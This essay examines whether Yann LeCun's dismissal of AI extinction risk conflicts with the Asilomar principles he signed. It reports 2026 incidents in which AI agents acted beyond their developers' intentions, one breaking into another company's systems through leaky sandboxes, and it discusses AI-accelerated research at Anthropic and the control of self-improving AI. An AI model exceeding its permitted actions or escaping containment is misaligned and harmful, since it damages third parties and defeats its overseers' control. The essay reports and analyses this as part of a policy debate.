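LeCun's premise also assumes that developers will recognise a dangerous system in time. In 2026 AI agents at several companies acted in ways their developers had not intended, and in one case broke into another company's systems. Forlini (2026) asked him about these incidents in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an October interview for Fortune. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and system design. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, but the sandboxes meant to contain them "were leaky and horribly designed". Constantin (2026) reported the same explanation in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

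He may be right about the cause. But in 2019 he had said that people smart enough to design superintelligent machines and foolish enough to leave out the safeguards could exist only in a fantasy world. Seven years later he said that some of the most capable AI developers didn't understand basic cybersecurity. The incidents don't refute him, because these agents were nowhere near superintelligent and the incidents were not catastrophes. They are still evidence that developers can be skilled at building AI without being skilled at containing it, which Russell's argument depends on.

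Bengio suggested in 2019 that the disagreement might be only a difference in risk tolerance. He wrote that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving value alignment, while Russell was not because the remaining risk was existential. LeCun never adopted that figure, and Bengio's explanation leaves out LeCun's view that people could contain a misaligned machine.

Several layers of protection can easily produce such confidence. If good objectives, timely corrections and a refusal to deploy each had an independent 10% chance of failing, all three would fail together only 0.1% of the time. But the failures probably aren't independent, because a company in a hurry is more likely to write a careless objective, miss the warning signs and release the system anyway.

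### How sure is he?

LeCun's wording has hardened over the years. In the 2019 Facebook thread, he disputed only that there was "a high risk" of accidentally building an existential threat, although he also wrote that such threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell gave climate change as a counterexample, since nobody had designed it.

In April 2023 LeCun called it "preposterous" to think that intelligent systems would inevitably want to take over, or would destroy humanity through negligence. Around the same time he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that he didn't think Bengio or Geoffrey Hinton saw a significant probability of AI killing everyone. Both men signed the statement on extinction risk the following month. In June, Fortune (2023) contrasted his view with that of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us".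 When the Wall Street Journal asked LeCun in October 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S."

Fortune reported in an October 2026 headline that LeCun had "zero concerns" about human extinction. In Forlini's article, the phrase refers to the incidents with AI agents, but the headline still reflects his view, since he also said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

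LeCun has been less definite about probabilities. In a 2023 conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, he gave a "very low probability" to people being smart enough to build superintelligence but not smart enough to design good objectives for it. A figure of less than 0.01% has circulated under his name since April 2024, but it seems to be someone else's conversion into a number of his remark that AI was less likely than an asteroid to wipe people out. Axios reported in September 2026 that he considered any estimate a wild guess, but thought AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

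The risks in those two comparisons differ greatly in size. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million from asteroids and comets, and one in a thousand from nuclear war. By his estimates, a person could consider AI a hundred times less dangerous than nuclear war and still ten times more dangerous than an asteroid.

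## Whether the signature and the later view conflict

LeCun signed the Asilomar list in 2017 and now says that extinction by AI doesn't worry him at all. His view could conflict with a principle in several ways:

- In a contradiction, the principle and the view can't both be true. Where the principle is a rule about how to think or act, holding the view breaks the rule.
- In a tension, both can be true, but one leaves the other with nothing to do.
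- In a change of emphasis, both still matter, but LeCun talks much more about one of them than he did in 2017.

### Alignment, limits and importance

Under principle 10, designers should make sure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous AI align with human values. LeCun showed a design for this at Asilomar and was still proposing much the same one eight years later. In a July 2025 conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he told Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic that objectives and guardrails would make future systems safe by construction. He conceded that designing guardrails good enough to prevent intrinsically dangerous behaviour was "not a solved problem". This view does not conflict with his support for principle 10, since someone who thinks the problem is unsolved has good reason to want that principle.

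Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about upper limits on AI. LeCun's best-known claim, that language models are a dead end, is about the limits of one method, not of AI as a whole. He told Thompson that he considers them a dead end only as a route to human-level AI. One reason is that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question, whereas people can think for longer about a hard one. He expected another kind of system to reach human level ("Something will get there"), possibly within a decade.

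His claim that a hard takeoff is "utterly impossible" is harder to reconcile with principle 19. Even if the claim concerns only speed and sets no final upper limit, it limits what AI can do by a given date. If machines reached human level one January and couldn't become superintelligent in under three years, their abilities would be capped for those three years. The principle's rationale, a lack of consensus, also applies to takeoff speed. This is the closest LeCun comes to contradicting something he signed, though he made the claim in a Twitter argument, and saying "very unlikely" instead of "utterly impossible" would remove the problem.

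Principle 20, on the importance of advanced AI, does not conflict with LeCun's later view. He expects AI assistants to mediate every interaction people have with the digital world, and he told Thompson that the biggest danger was too little choice among them.

### Very unlikely, or zero?

How well LeCun's views fit principle 21 depends on which of his statements one uses. The principle calls for effort on a risk in proportion to its expected impact, so it is compatible with the "very low probability" he mentioned in 2023. Even a probability of zero wouldn't contradict the principle, but there would be a tension, since the words "or existential" would then refer to no real risk.

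His remarks to Thompson suggest a kinder reading. He said the likelihood of AI causing harm was extremely small, comparable to that of a jetliner accident. Jetliners are safe because engineers and regulators have spent decades on planning and mitigation, and principle 21 requires the same for AI risks. On this reading, he isn't worried because he expects people to do that work, and he still wants it done.

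Thompson objected that governments regulate aviation heavily and AI hardly at all. The comparison also leaves out the stakes. A one-in-ten-million chance of losing a plane with 200 people on board is an expected loss of 0.00002 lives, while the same chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800. LeCun also blamed the 2026 incidents with AI agents on "horribly designed" sandboxes, which meant that some leading developers hadn't done the necessary safety work. To a person who accepts principle 21, that would seem to be a reason for concern.

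### Is anyone building a self-improving system?

Principle 22 requires strict control of self-improving AI only if people design such systems, so LeCun's later view doesn't contradict it. By November 2026, though, there was evidence that people were starting to design them.

The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team examined employee surveys, data on computing and staffing, and performance data for released and unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help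 from AI.

The estimate is loose. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of the case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

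Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious, agreeing with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low but finding it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

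On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

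Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress implies a far larger boost to the researchers. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so progress in algorithms would have to be two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so this speedup would take four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times to allow for the easy ideas running out, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff, asked informally, estimated about twelve times.

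Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers get faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments. In his formula, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45. Doubling progress would therefore take about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stayed fixed, but only twice as much if computing power also doubled. When Tadepalli counts the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half, though it would still be substantial.

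The remaining question is how to read "designed to". Claude is a general-purpose model that researchers use to write code and run experiments, and people still run the research, so on a narrow reading nobody designed it to improve itself. A broader reading also considers the developer's aims. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports the company's claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

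The broader reading fits the principle's purpose better. A rapid rise in capability would be just as hard to control if a model helped its developers train a successor as if it rewrote its own code. The principle also covers systems that "could" lead to such a rise, so it applies before one happens. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. On this reading, research at Anthropic at least partly meets the condition.

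If so, a commitment that was only hypothetical when LeCun signed now applies to him. He can honour it without wanting AI to slow down. At the Seoul forum in October 2026, he opposed calls to slow development, 박 reported, but he also spoke of the need for proper safety standards. His views on regulation are harder to reconcile with the commitment. In The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021), he said he generally favoured regulating "a particular application rather than a technology". A model that speeds up research inside a laboratory may have no outside users and no product for a regulator to inspect. Strict control of such a model would have to come from the company itself or from rules about the technology, and LeCun tends to oppose such rules.

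### Open models and the common good

Under Principle 23, superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". LeCun has probably argued for this idea more than for any other long-term principle. He wants developers to publish models that anyone can download and adapt, as Meta did with its Llama models. He told Thompson that people need a choice of assistants with different languages, values and biases for the same reason they need a diverse press. He also proposed that countries train future models together, each contributing computing power and keeping control of its own data.

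The other half of the principle, that superintelligence should serve only "widely shared ethical ideals", is harder to reconcile with open release. Once people can download a model, they can also retrain it for purposes that few others share. The safeguard objective in LeCun's own design was supposed to be "immutable", but a developer can't stop a stranger from editing a copy. LeCun answers that open software is safer because more people inspect it. That is a good argument about accidental flaws but a weaker one about deliberate misuse. In Fortune (2024), Bengio called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but didn't think it was good in all circumstances.

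### What he has supported and opposed since

LeCun did not sign the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and said at the time that he disagreed with its premise. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Bengio and Russell backed the letter, and LeCun was a sceptic who had signed the Asilomar principles.

LeCun also did not sign the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. The Decoder noted that Meta was missing too, although the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed. We can't infer his reason from a missing signature, but declining to sign would be consistent with endorsing the Asilomar principles. The statement called for reducing the risk of extinction to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while Principle 21 requires only effort in proportion to the risk. Someone who thinks the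 risk is tiny can therefore accept the principle and reject the statement.

That October he did sign Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that hasty regulation can concentrate power. Like the Asilomar list, the statement was a broad text for people who disagreed, in this case about how developers should release open models. It doesn't mention extinction, so it is better evidence of LeCun's views on control of AI than of his views on extinction risk.

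In 2024 the argument turned to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Fortune (2024) listed LeCun among the bill's critics, who complained that its language was vague and that it focused on models rather than their uses. Lovely (2024) quotes him asking whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". In a letter to California's leaders, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

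The Future of Life Institute announced in 2018 that California had unanimously endorsed the Asilomar principles. Six years later, two of the best-known signatories took opposite sides on a bill about the risks named in principle 21. Both positions were consistent with signing, because the principle calls for efforts "commensurate" with the expected impact of the risks, which rules out too much effort as well as too little. A person who expects very little harm can therefore cite it against a burdensome law. But LeCun would then need to explain what measures would be proportionate, and "regulate applications" doesn't specify any for risks that arise before a company has released anything.

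Hinton and Bengio both signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) does not name LeCun as a signatory. This is weak evidence that he didn't sign, because the statement has over 100,000 signatures and the article names only a few. But he opposed even a slowdown a year later, so it is very unlikely that he would support a ban.

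### Why his position seems to have shifted

The simplest explanation is that LeCun was always a sceptic and signed principles that a sceptic could accept. This fits most of the record, including his 2017 slides, the Axios interview and his 2019 article. Principles 22 and 23 are conditional, but principles 19 to 21 apply whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence. On this explanation, he would have had to accept those three as modest statements about an uncertain future.

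LeCun's tone did change, most visibly in 2023, when the argument about risk turned to law. In a video script on the three Turing Award winners, jai quotes him calling people who warned of severe and imminent danger "professional scaremongers". That October, Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that he had accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "massive corporate lobbying". He thought they wanted to capture the regulators, and the "catastrophe" he feared was a small number of companies controlling AI.

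LeCun already preferred to regulate applications in 2021, before there was much talk of laws to prevent extinction. The policy debate gave him a reason to defend that position more loudly, which is a change of emphasis rather than of position. His account of his opponents has changed more than his view of AI. In 2023 he accused Amodei of spreading fear out of self-interest. In 2026 he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", and that telling people AI could kill them all was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. The two accusations are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Amodei was cynically inventing the danger and the second that he believed in it.

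LeCun's employer, Meta, may have shaped his view. Meta gained from open models, which put pressure on rivals that sold access to closed ones. LeCun often spoke in his official role, including in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), his statement to the Senate intelligence committee. Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* describes the AI Alliance, a group headed by Meta and IBM that promotes open AI. The alliance opposed SB 1047 for placing "undue burdens" on open-source development, an objection close to LeCun's own concerns.

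The timing counts against his employers' interests as a full explanation. LeCun was a sceptic before Meta had any Llama models to defend, and he was at least as dismissive after he left Meta in 2025. He still has a commercial interest, however, because his new company, AMI Labs, has an approach that competes with language models. An investor who believed that Anthropic was close to superintelligence would have little reason to back AMI. His interests are consistent with his beliefs, and he may well have chosen both jobs because of what he already believed. His long-standing scepticism explains the substance of his view, and the fight over regulation explains much of its tone. His employers' interests therefore add little to the explanation, though they may have made it easier for him to speak out.

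### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio signed the same list, and neither his signature nor LeCun's was a prediction of doom. He told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that he thought it was "important to send a message" even though he didn't agree with all the wording. He confirmed that he hadn't been thinking about AI safety as much before the conference, and said that the discussions there, especially Russell's talk, had left a strong impression on him.

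Bengio later became alarmed, and in May 2023 he published "How Rogue AIs May Arise", an essay about autonomous systems that could endanger humanity. The contrast with his earlier view is clearest on principle 10. In 2017 he told Conn that "assured" was perhaps too strong a word for aligning AI with human values, because perfect alignment might be impossible, and that he would have preferred something like "we'll do our best". Eight years later he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. He had first responded to the possibility that alignment can't be assured by asking for a weaker commitment, and now he wanted limits on AI itself.

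LeCun and Bengio share a worry that AI will concentrate power. In 2017 Bengio told Conn he feared that AI would worsen the concentration of wealth and power, and that people might use it irresponsibly or maliciously for personal gain. LeCun has warned for years about a few companies controlling AI. LeCun concluded that developers should publish their models, while Bengio came to think that some models could be too dangerous to publish.
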